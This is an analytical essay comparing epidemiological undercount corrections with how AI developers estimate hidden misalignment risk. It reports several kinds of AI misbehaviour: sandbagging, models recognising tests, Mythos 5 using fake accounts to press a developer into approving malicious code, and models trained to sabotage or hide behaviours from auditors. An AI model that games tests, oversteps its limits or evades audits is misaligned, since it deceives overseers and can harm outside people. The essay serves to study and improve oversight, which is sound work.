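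This makes the risk estimate depend more on a model's abilities than on its aims. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan without being stopped, the risk is low even if nobody can tell what its aims are. Ability is also easier to test than aims, though a model might underperform on purpose, which is why OpenAI made this behavior, called sandbagging, a Research Category. A model that hid its abilities everywhere would have to do poor work for its users as well as its testers, and Anthropic's own staff use Model 2 heavily.

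But the argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has to be made again for each new model. Anthropic listed the possibility that the relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. A more capable model with the same test results could be much more dangerous, because limited ability would no longer keep it from doing serious harm if the tests had missed something.

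METR was much less satisfied with the tests and monitoring themselves. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In terms of the formula, METR doubted that s was high. Methods that would lead to a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low provide little evidence that it is low. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

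METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it included no tests of the models or the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

A rating of "low" can thus come from two very different states of knowledge. Someone who reads only the rating might think Anthropic had used a good test for hidden misalignment and found none, but METR agreed with the rating mostly for other reasons.

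### A subject that can respond to the test

A test's sensitivity is harder to estimate for hidden misalignment than for vCJD. A laboratory can estimate how often it misses the vCJD protein in an appendix by testing tissue from people known to have had the disease. That estimate should still hold next year, because an infection does not adjust its behaviour to the test. Nobody has a comparable set of models with confirmed hidden aims that arose by accident. Developers can plant faults in a model and see whether testers find them, but planted faults may be easier to find than unintended ones.

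An AI test can also become less sensitive as models improve. Mowshowitz argues that the ability to recognise tests matters most in the models that testers most want to catch. A harmless model would behave well whether or not it recognised the test. A test could therefore work well on most models and still miss the dangerous ones.

AI testers have some advantages over pathologists. They can run the same model thousands of times, vary the situation and read its written reasoning, while a pathologist has only one appendix per patient to examine. A positive result can still be hard to interpret, as it was in the British control groups. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press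 a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data, so it may have been pursuing that task without regard for limits, with no hidden aim of its own. Such behaviour is dangerous either way, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trying to avoid detection.

Newer models did better on this kind of test. If fewer appendices from a later generation tested positive, doctors could reasonably conclude that fewer people were infected, but the models' better results are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised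 the test.

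## Hurricane Maria and food poisoning: estimating cases nobody recorded

Unlike people who test AI models for hidden aims, epidemiologists often have other data to compare their records with, such as deaths in a normal year, a survey of people who were ill at home, or a second list of patients. Without such data, they can ask experts for estimates and give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

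### Counting deaths above the usual number

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and the government's first official toll was 64 deaths. A later government-commissioned study put the toll at 2,975, more than 46 times as high, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*.

The first count depended on doctors linking each death to the storm, and Puerto Rico had not yet adopted the CDC's procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. A doctor would easily recognise a drowning as a storm death, but if a patient died because a clinic had no power for dialysis, the doctor might write only "kidney failure" on the certificate. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* adds that relying on paper documents made it hard to gather all the death reports. After the storm, the Department of Health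 required every licensed doctor to train in certifying disaster-related deaths.

Researchers can avoid judging individual deaths by estimating excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the disaster

Suppose an island of 2 million people normally has 3,600 deaths in the last three months of the year. After a storm, it registers 6,000 in those months, so the excess is 2,400. Now suppose 100,000 people left after the storm. With 5% fewer residents, the expected number of deaths falls to 3,420, and the excess rises to 2,580. If the sickest people left first, the expected number would be lower still.

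Choices like these partly explain why estimates for the same storm differ. A review of the estimates for Maria concluded that there may have been 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths between September 2017 and early spring 2018, after accounting for people who had left. Researchers who stopped counting earlier, or who didn't account for people leaving, would get a different number from the same death register.

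They can also survey households and ask who has died. Suppose they visit homes with 10,000 of the island's residents and hear of 30 deaths in the three months, when 18 would be normal. Multiplying the 12 extra deaths by 200 to cover the whole island again gives 2,400. But a sample of this size could easily have produced anything from 19 to 41 deaths by chance, so the estimate could be anywhere from 200 to 4,600. Chance would change the register's total of 6,000 by only about 150 deaths either way.

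A survey is still worth doing if many deaths go unregistered. Interviewers can also ask how each person died, as they did in the verbal autopsies that revealed India's snakebite deaths. But a survey will miss people who lived alone, because nobody is left in the home to report their deaths.

Subtracting expected deaths requires a nearly complete death register from before and after the event, and the result doesn't show what killed the additional people. *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020* (Azofeifa, Valencia and colleagues, 2021) therefore used excess deaths only as an upper bound on the island's COVID-19 deaths, with the number of confirmed and probable deaths as the lower bound.

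The method also works badly for slow harms. Rabies kills people in Tanzania every year, so the expected number of deaths already includes those from rabies and the excess is zero. Asbestos deaths rose so gradually that a comparison with the previous few years would have missed most of them.

### Multiplying up from confirmed cases

Most food poisoning never reaches an official record. To estimate the total, epidemiologists follow an infection through each step at which it could drop out of the count. The shares in this example are invented:

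| Step | Share of people who get past it | People left out of 1,000 infected |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a doctor | 16% | 160 |
| Gives a stool sample | 20% | 32 |
| Laboratory tests the sample for Salmonella | 95% | 30 |
| Test finds Salmonella | 85% | 26 |
| Laboratory reports the case | 100% | 26 |

Multiplying the shares gives a sensitivity of 0.0258. Dividing 1 by that gives a multiplier of about 39, so each recorded case stands for about 39 infections.

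The real American multiplier for Salmonella is also about 39. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated it in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* for the newest national estimates, which describe 2019. They took confirmed cases from the Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network (FoodNet), which federal and state agencies run in areas with about 15% of the population. Because FoodNet actively seeks out laboratory diagnoses, the researchers assumed that it missed no confirmed cases in those areas.

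Researchers estimated how many food poisoning cases never reached a laboratory from a survey that asked people with recent diarrhoea whether they had seen a doctor and given a sample. Separate surveys showed which germs laboratories tested for.

For Typhimurium, a common type of Salmonella, the calculation starts with 6,287 confirmed cases a year. Multiplying by 39 gives about 245,000 infections. About 7% of patients caught the infection abroad, which leaves 228,000. Food caused an estimated 59% of those, or about 135,000. The published 90% range is 63,000 to 227,000.

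The multiplier varies a great deal between germs:

| Germ | Confirmed cases a year | Infections per confirmed case | Illnesses from food eaten in the US (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter | 72,218 | 52.8 | 1,870,000 (696,000–3,760,000) |
| Salmonella, excluding typhoid | 55,982 | about 39 | 1,280,000 (866,000–1,760,000) |
| E. coli O157 | 5,069 | 38.9 | 86,200 (31,400–201,000) |
| Listeria, severe cases | 779 | 1.7 | 1,250 (1,080–1,460) |

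Severe Listeria infections are so serious that most patients see a doctor and get a blood test, so officials already have most of the cases. The undercount is largest for illnesses that people usually recover from at home. Comparing only confirmed cases would therefore overstate the importance of Listeria relative to Campylobacter, although Listeria kills a far larger share of the people it infects.

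A small change in method can shift an estimate as much as a real change in disease. In 2011, Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues used a Salmonella multiplier of 29.3. They adjusted for people with bloody diarrhoea being more likely to seek care, but not for age, fever and other factors that the newer study included. With the old multiplier, the new Salmonella estimate would be about a quarter lower. The published rise from 1.03 million to 1.28 million illnesses is therefore poor evidence that more Americans were getting sick, especially since laboratories had also adopted more sensitive tests.

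Multipliers are less reliable when they are large and borrowed from another disease. For Clostridium perfringens, which often causes outbreaks after large shared meals, Scallan Walter and colleagues had only 811 confirmed cases a year, all from reported outbreaks. They multiplied these by 28.9 to account for cases outside reported outbreaks and by 38.1 for undiagnosed cases, a figure borrowed from Salmonella. This gave an estimate of 889,000 illnesses a year, with a range of 19,300 to 3.09 million. The top of the range is 160 times the bottom, so the estimate is little help in deciding how much to spend on fighting this germ.

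The method also needs some recorded cases. If laboratories don't test for a germ, its count is zero, and multiplying zero still gives zero. *Food-related illness and death in the United States* (Mead, Slutsker and colleagues, 1999) reduced this problem by estimating illness from all causes, known and unknown. It attributed 14 million of 76 million annual illnesses to known germs and the other 62 million to agents nobody had identified. Officials could at least see from that large remainder that their list of germs was incomplete.

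### Cutting the data behind the estimates

Petrie-Flom Center's *Watch Out! Funding Cuts, Food Safety Surveillance, and Federalism* (2025) describes FoodNet as the federal government's only active surveillance system for foodborne illness. On July 1, 2025, CDC cut the number of germs that FoodNet sites must track from eight to two, Salmonella and Shiga toxin-producing E. coli (the group that includes O157). Reporting of Campylobacter, Cyclospora, Listeria, Shigella, Vibrio and Yersinia became optional, according to CIDRAP's *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program*. CDC said funding had not kept pace with the cost of tracking all eight, as Food Safety Tech's *The CDC quietly scaled back FoodNet from Eight to just Two Pathogens* reports.

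The change matters less for Listeria than for Campylobacter, because CDC's Listeria estimate comes from a separate national system. The Campylobacter estimate starts from FoodNet's count, so if some sites stop reporting, researchers will have to extrapolate from fewer places.

CDC scientists co-wrote the new national estimates, which came out less than three months before the cut. The estimates put Campylobacter well above STEC for illnesses, hospital stays and deaths, yet CDC kept STEC on the required list and dropped Campylobacter. The agency may have had good reasons, such as STEC's potential for dangerous outbreaks. But as with depression, a large estimated burden did not secure funding, in this case for counting infections.

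### Comparing two lists

Multipliers require surveys of people's behaviour, but capture-recapture needs only two lists of cases and a way to tell who is on both. Ecologists developed it to count animals, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains. They catch and tag some fish, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, about half of all the fish in the lake probably do. With patients, researchers use a name or date of birth instead of a tag.

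With n1 cases on one list, n2 on the other and m on both:

total ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose a hospital lists 200 patients with some disease, a laboratory lists 150, and 100 patients are on both lists. Two-thirds of the laboratory's patients are on the hospital's list, which suggests that the hospital's list includes two-thirds of all cases. The estimated total is then 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300. The two lists contain 250 different people, so about 50 cases are on neither list.

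Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, applied this to two sets of records. Belgium's national reference laboratory had 11,017 Salmonella cases, a smaller network of laboratories had 4,548, and 3,869 were in both. The formula gives a total of 12,950 cases, so the reference laboratory had recorded about 85% of them. As a check, the researchers asked all of the country's licensed bacteriology laboratories how many cases they had diagnosed in 2019, and 96% took part. This survey put the reference laboratory's coverage at 83%, close to the first estimate.

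But the Belgian figure covers only diagnosed cases. Someone who stays at home with diarrhoea is on neither list, and capture-recapture can't count people who have no chance of being on any list. In the United States, roughly 38 of every 39 Salmonella infections go unconfirmed, so comparing laboratories' records there would miss nearly all of the undercount.

Matching errors can also distort the result. If researchers fail to match a patient's records, they count that patient as two people, which makes the overlap too small and the total too large. Van Goethem and colleagues had left out records without a date of birth, sex or postcode because they couldn't match them. When they put those records back, the estimate rose to about 15,350.

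The more serious problem is dependence between the lists. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a patient's chance of being on the other. In the invented example, suppose that the true total is always 300 and that the lists always contain 200 and 150 patients:

| How the lists are related | Patients on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 100 | 300 |
| Patients on one are more likely to be on the other | 125 | 240 |
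| Patients on one are less likely to be on the other | 80 | 375 |

When the same people tend to be on both lists, the estimate is too low and the records look more complete than they are. This may have happened with Legionnaires' disease in southern Belgium. *Legionnaires' disease* compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists, but the law required those microbiologists to notify cases too, so a doctor who was careful about one list would probably be careful about the other.

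Lists can also overlap too little. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared a list of breast cancer patients whose cases doctors had discussed at team meetings with a list of patients found through screening, which gave an estimate of 958 cases. A third list, from a tissue laboratory, showed that patients on one of the first two lists were less likely than expected to be on the other. When the researchers combined those two lists and compared them with the third, the estimate fell to about 803.

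For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. But even a third list provides information only about recorded patients. If mild cases rarely get onto any list, the lists will agree with one another while missing the same people. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a warning that researchers can't directly test whether the lists are independent or whether every case has the same chance of being on them.

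### Scoring the experts

People can catch Salmonella from food, water, animals or each other. A laboratory test doesn't show which, and most countries have no good data on how many cases come from each source. According to George Washington University's *The New Global Burden of Foodborne Disease Estimates* (2026), this is why global estimates of disease burden did not cover foodborne disease until 2015. Studies of disease burden already counted diarrhoea, so their figures included many of the victims, but nobody could tell how many of them food safety measures might have saved.

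To fill the gap, WHO asked experts and combined their answers with a method that Roger Cooke published in 1991. Each expert gives a best estimate for a quantity, along with a low and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. They do the same for calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't.

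Each expert then gets two scores. The accuracy score measures how well the expert's stated uncertainty fits the true answers. With 13 calibration questions, about 12 of the answers should fall between the expert's low and high values, and about half should be above the best estimates. The accuracy score is the probability that someone with perfectly judged uncertainty would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a very wide range, such as 1% to 99% for the share of cases caused by food, is rarely wrong but isn't useful.

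The two scores multiplied together determine an expert's weight. Suppose three experts estimate the share of some infection that comes from food:

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 39.8% | 40% |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 59.8% | 50% |
| C | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.4% | 90% |

A simple average of their estimates is 60%. With Cooke's weights it is 46%, because C is confident but was badly wrong on the calibration questions. Organisers can also exclude experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff.

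WHO used this method for its first foodborne estimates in 2015 and again for the 2026 edition. *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 160 experts on 40 hazards. Only 11% of the experts' accuracy scores were above 0.05, a common minimum standard, compared with 6% in 2015. Most of the experts were far too sure of themselves, even after training.

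That is a good reason to test experts before relying on them, but it is less clear whether the weights made the answers more accurate. Weighting everyone in a panel equally produced an average accuracy score of 0.41, while the team's preferred version of Cooke's weights scored 0.35. The weighted answers were much more precise, with ranges roughly half as wide, and they matched or beat equal weights on the combined score for accuracy and precision in 69% of panels. But the team tested both methods on the same calibration questions it had used to set the weights, which should have favoured Cooke's method. Small panels were part of the problem, since 150 of the 505 panels had only four experts.

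Experts' accuracy on the calibration questions can also be a poor guide to their accuracy on the study's main questions. The calibration questions covered subjects with published answers, such as food supply, sanitation and disease surveillance. An expert could know a country's food statistics well and still misjudge how its people catch a parasite.

Reviewers could detect some of the experts' wrong answers. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers replaced the experts' estimates for Toxoplasma because they contradicted the parasite's life cycle, and those for a tapeworm, Echinococcus multilocularis, because they conflicted with data. For a hazard with little known biology and no data, the reviewers would have had no way to notice such a mistake. The team did publish the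 experts' answers, without their names, so critics can recalculate the results with different weights.

### WHO's new total for unsafe food

The 2026 edition estimates that unsafe food caused 866 million illnesses and 1.52 million deaths in 2021. The 2015 edition estimated 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths for 2010. *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden* (Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2026) followed the GATHER reporting rules. WHO (2026) intends the new figures to help governments compare threats and allocate money.

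The number of deaths more than tripled mainly because WHO changed what it counted. In the new edition, germs and parasites caused about 400,000 deaths, close to the old total. Chemicals caused 1.12 million, which is 73% of the deaths, but only 0.7% of the illnesses. Almost all of the chemical deaths came from inorganic arsenic and lead, which the 2015 edition had left out. These metals do much of their damage through heart disease, which doctors have little reason to connect with food.

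After the 2015 edition, researchers published a separate estimate of 56,000 deaths a year from four metals in food. The new figure for metals is about 20 times as high, with a range of 388,000 to 2.08 million. The figure for lead alone is so uncertain that its range extends below zero. If the central estimates are roughly right, the 2015 total left out most of the deaths from unsafe food, and a better count of food poisoning cases would not have revealed them.

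## Which of these corrections AI frameworks can use

WHO could add arsenic and lead to its estimates because researchers had measured how much harm these metals do. Nobody has comparable measurements for most AI dangers. Researchers have tried some of the epidemiologists' methods on AI anyway, and developers have begun to borrow another approach from aviation and nuclear power.

### Asking experts to estimate cyber risk

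AI companies' frameworks usually measure what a model can do, and stop there. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that nobody can then tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Their team, led by the research group SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. Each model multiplies four quantities:

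expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 ransomware gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The total damage is $20 million a year. With AI, there might be 120 gangs each attempting 30 attacks a year, with 8% succeeding at a cost of $250,000 each. The damage would then be $72 million a year, 3.6 times as much, although no single factor has doubled.

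The real models break an attack into steps and tie the estimates to two hacking benchmarks. For example, an expert might estimate how many gangs would attack if they had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

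The other eight models needed far more estimates than busy people could be asked to give, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human expert looked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two it was lower, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline figures, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average.

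The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline.

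The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its factors, so these gaps compound. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who argue over whether a risk is "high" or "moderate" may not know whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage from each attack.

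The study had no equivalent of Cooke's calibration questions. The team could compare the experts with one another, but all nine could have been wrong in the same direction. Researchers could instead ask experts to predict the results of experiments, such as a trial that measures how often people break into a test network with and without AI. Murray and colleagues would like more trials, but such trials are expensive and sometimes infeasible.

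Hacking also had benchmarks and records of past attacks before anyone consulted the experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists it among the most developed areas of quantitative AI risk modelling. So this method has made much of its progress on a danger that was already comparatively easy to measure. Experts could also give a range for hidden misalignment, but they would have no confirmed cases to base it on. Publishing a very wide range would still be better than leaving a blank, which readers might take for zero.

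### Whether incident reports can reveal the undercount

Incident reports could give officials a record of AI harm, much as disease notifications give them a record of illness. The EU's AI Act and a California law require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

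Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover an important case, the break-in by OpenAI's models. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep, which could make a later recount impossible. Anthropic found its fourth break-in months afterwards only because it still had the records.

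Anyone can also submit incidents to two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which covers controversies as well. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that they held 657 and 905 incidents in May 2024. With two lists, capture-recapture looks possible. If 400 incidents were on both, the estimated total would be 657 × 905 ÷ 400, or about 1,490 incidents.

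At best, that total would estimate how many incidents reached the news, because both databases draw mainly on news and trade media (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). A famous incident will probably be on both lists, and one that no journalist heard about will probably be on neither. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases based on media coverage also overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations.

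Matching the lists would also be difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database sometimes puts closely related events under one title, while a third database, run by the OECD, includes articles that combine several stories. The paper argues that so much AI harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible, but a lower bound can't show whether the true number is twice as high or 100 times as high.

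Reports to several states wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer would often report the same incident to each. California will also publish only anonymised totals, so outsiders couldn't match its cases with anyone else's. A more useful second list would come from people who don't depend on the developer or the press, such as hospitals or the owners of systems that a model has entered. Officials could match those people's records with the developers' reports.

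A survey could provide a multiplier, as it did for food poisoning. Researchers could ask a random sample of people whether an AI system has cost them money or damaged their health. If one in 50 of those who say yes had reported the harm, each report would represent about 50 cases. But the survey would miss people who never realised that an AI system had deceived them, and people whose losses were too gradual to notice.

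### Planting faults to test the auditors

Developers can estimate how sensitive their audits are by planting faults and checking whether the audits find them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor tested all five models. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, read the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly within two hours.

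Catching all three saboteurs doesn't establish that the audit is very sensitive. If the audit catches each saboteur with probability s, it catches all three with probability s³, which is above 5% for any s above about 37%. The result is therefore compatible with an audit that misses more than half of such models.

On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Anthropic learned of a weakness in its audit that it could try to fix. The test was easy in another respect, since Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

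*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hidden behaviours can be found in models trained not to confess them. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

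| Models tested | Investigator's method | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| All models | Best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Models with a behaviour about animal welfare | Ordinary conversation | 94% (60 of 64) |
| Models that deferred to users | Ordinary conversation | 27% (17 of 64) |

The best tool used a second AI system to write many varied texts for the model to continue. Its success rates were above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

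The overall rates can go into the formula for a clean test. If a model had a 10% chance of being misaligned beforehand, a clean audit with a sensitivity of 35.5% would lower that to 6.7%, and one with a sensitivity of 58% would lower it to 4.5%. But these figures hold only if accidental misalignment is as easy to find as the planted kind. Unlike a real auditor, the investigator also knew that every model had something to find. The set included no harmless models, so the results don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might find more.

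Planted faults are still the correction AI frameworks could adopt most directly. A framework could require developers to publish how they planted each kind of fault and how often their audits found it. A single average would hide the difference between the 94% and the 27%. Treutlein and colleagues suggest harder tests, using models that underperform subtly, conceal their aims or recognise audits. An audit that passes these tests might still miss a real case, but clean results from an audit that fails them shouldn't count for much.

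### A reserved place for unknown dangers

All of these methods start with a danger that someone has already identified. WHO's list of priority diseases includes "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease that could cause a serious epidemic. An AI framework could include a similar placeholder, but Murray and colleagues' method couldn't put a number on it, because the method multiplies baseline figures for attackers and attempts, and an attack that nobody has yet made has none. They write that completely new threats would need a different kind of risk modelling.

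A category for unknown dangers would probably not stop any release, because a company can't set a threshold for a danger it can't describe. In 2023, OpenAI did require its staff to look for "unknown unknowns", but two years later it dropped this search as a separate element of its framework.

A reserved category could still bind a company if it came with duties that others could check. For example, a developer could promise to spend a tenth of its testing time on open-ended tests, keep complete records, and monitor every model that uses tools. These precautions would help with many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of. An outsider with access to the records could check that the developer had done the work, even without knowing what it was meant to find.

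### Making developers argue for safety

Under a capability threshold, a developer may go ahead unless a test shows danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer using a safety case must instead make this argument first, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

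OpenAI applied the idea to training in its September guidelines. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

- The documents cover training against misalignment, isolation of the model and monitoring.
- Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
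- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

OpenAI can do all of this without knowing how likely its model is to be misaligned. An auditor can also check much of it, including whether someone wrote a dissent report and the team answered it.

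OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more basic problem, which is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It adds that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. A safety case therefore moves the burden of proof to the developer but doesn't guarantee that the developer can meet it. Reviewers must still decide whether to accept weak evidence, as METR largely had to do with Anthropic's report.

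The procedure also depends on people being willing to object. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend their conduct, say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and urge OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors. This is one side's account, but if colleagues are afraid to speak, the dissent reports may be less frank than intended under the guidelines.

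### The case for requiring measurement

A measurability requirement protects developers from arbitrary alarm. Without one, anyone who could describe a catastrophe might demand a delay, and no result could satisfy them. Measurement also helps teams direct their effort, because they can use changes in a score to learn whether their work is helping. Once OpenAI had a score for sycophancy, for example, it could compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o and use the score in training.

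Regulators also need something to measure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that without common standards regulators can't set requirements and examiners can't enforce them. It proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI, as it does for nuclear facilities, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, loss-of-control levels written in six months would probably have to be based on little more than a model's abilities.

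But outsiders can sometimes check a company's conduct without measuring the danger. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could look for the documents without knowing whether Astra might escape human control.

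A framework could therefore keep measurable duties while dropping the rule that the danger must be measurable. It would still need a way to screen out arbitrary claims of danger. OpenAI's plausibility and severity criteria could partly do this, since they require an identifiable chain of causes to very serious harm. Applying them would take more judgement than using a test, and companies and their critics would argue about them more often.

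### Letting uncertainty trigger study or caution

If a danger meets those two criteria but nobody can test for it, a framework could require the developer to study it, and to take precautions if the model seems capable of causing the harm. Developers already do something like this by choice. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay.

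Requiring caution under uncertainty would change what a company gains from better tests. Under OpenAI's 2025 criteria, a good test for deception could turn a Research Category into a Tracked Category, with thresholds that might delay a release. Under the new rule, the same test could let the company release a safe model sooner. Companies would also be tempted to build tests that models would always pass, so outsiders would need to check the tests, perhaps by seeing whether they detect deliberately planted faults.

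The rule could be expensive. Suppose a developer delays ten releases for extra study at a cost of $200 million each. One of the ten models has a dangerous hidden fault, and the study has a 50% chance of finding it. The delays cost $2 billion and prevent half a disaster on average, so they are worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $4 billion. Planting faults on purpose could help developers estimate the study's chance of finding one, but nobody knows how many models have such a fault.

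Delay can also do harm, for instance when the new model is safer than the one it would replace or when a less careful competitor moves ahead. No developer can rule out hidden misalignment, so a rule that required a pause for every serious uncertainty would stop every release.

The response should therefore depend on what a model could do. Studying a danger takes little enough effort that frameworks can require it whenever the danger is plausible and severe. Monitoring takes more effort, but work can continue in the meantime. Pauses make sense mainly for models that could cause a catastrophe if they were misaligned. A pause would also need a stated condition for ending it, such as an audit that reliably finds saboteur models planted to test it. Without such a condition, the pause could last forever if nobody learns to test for the danger.
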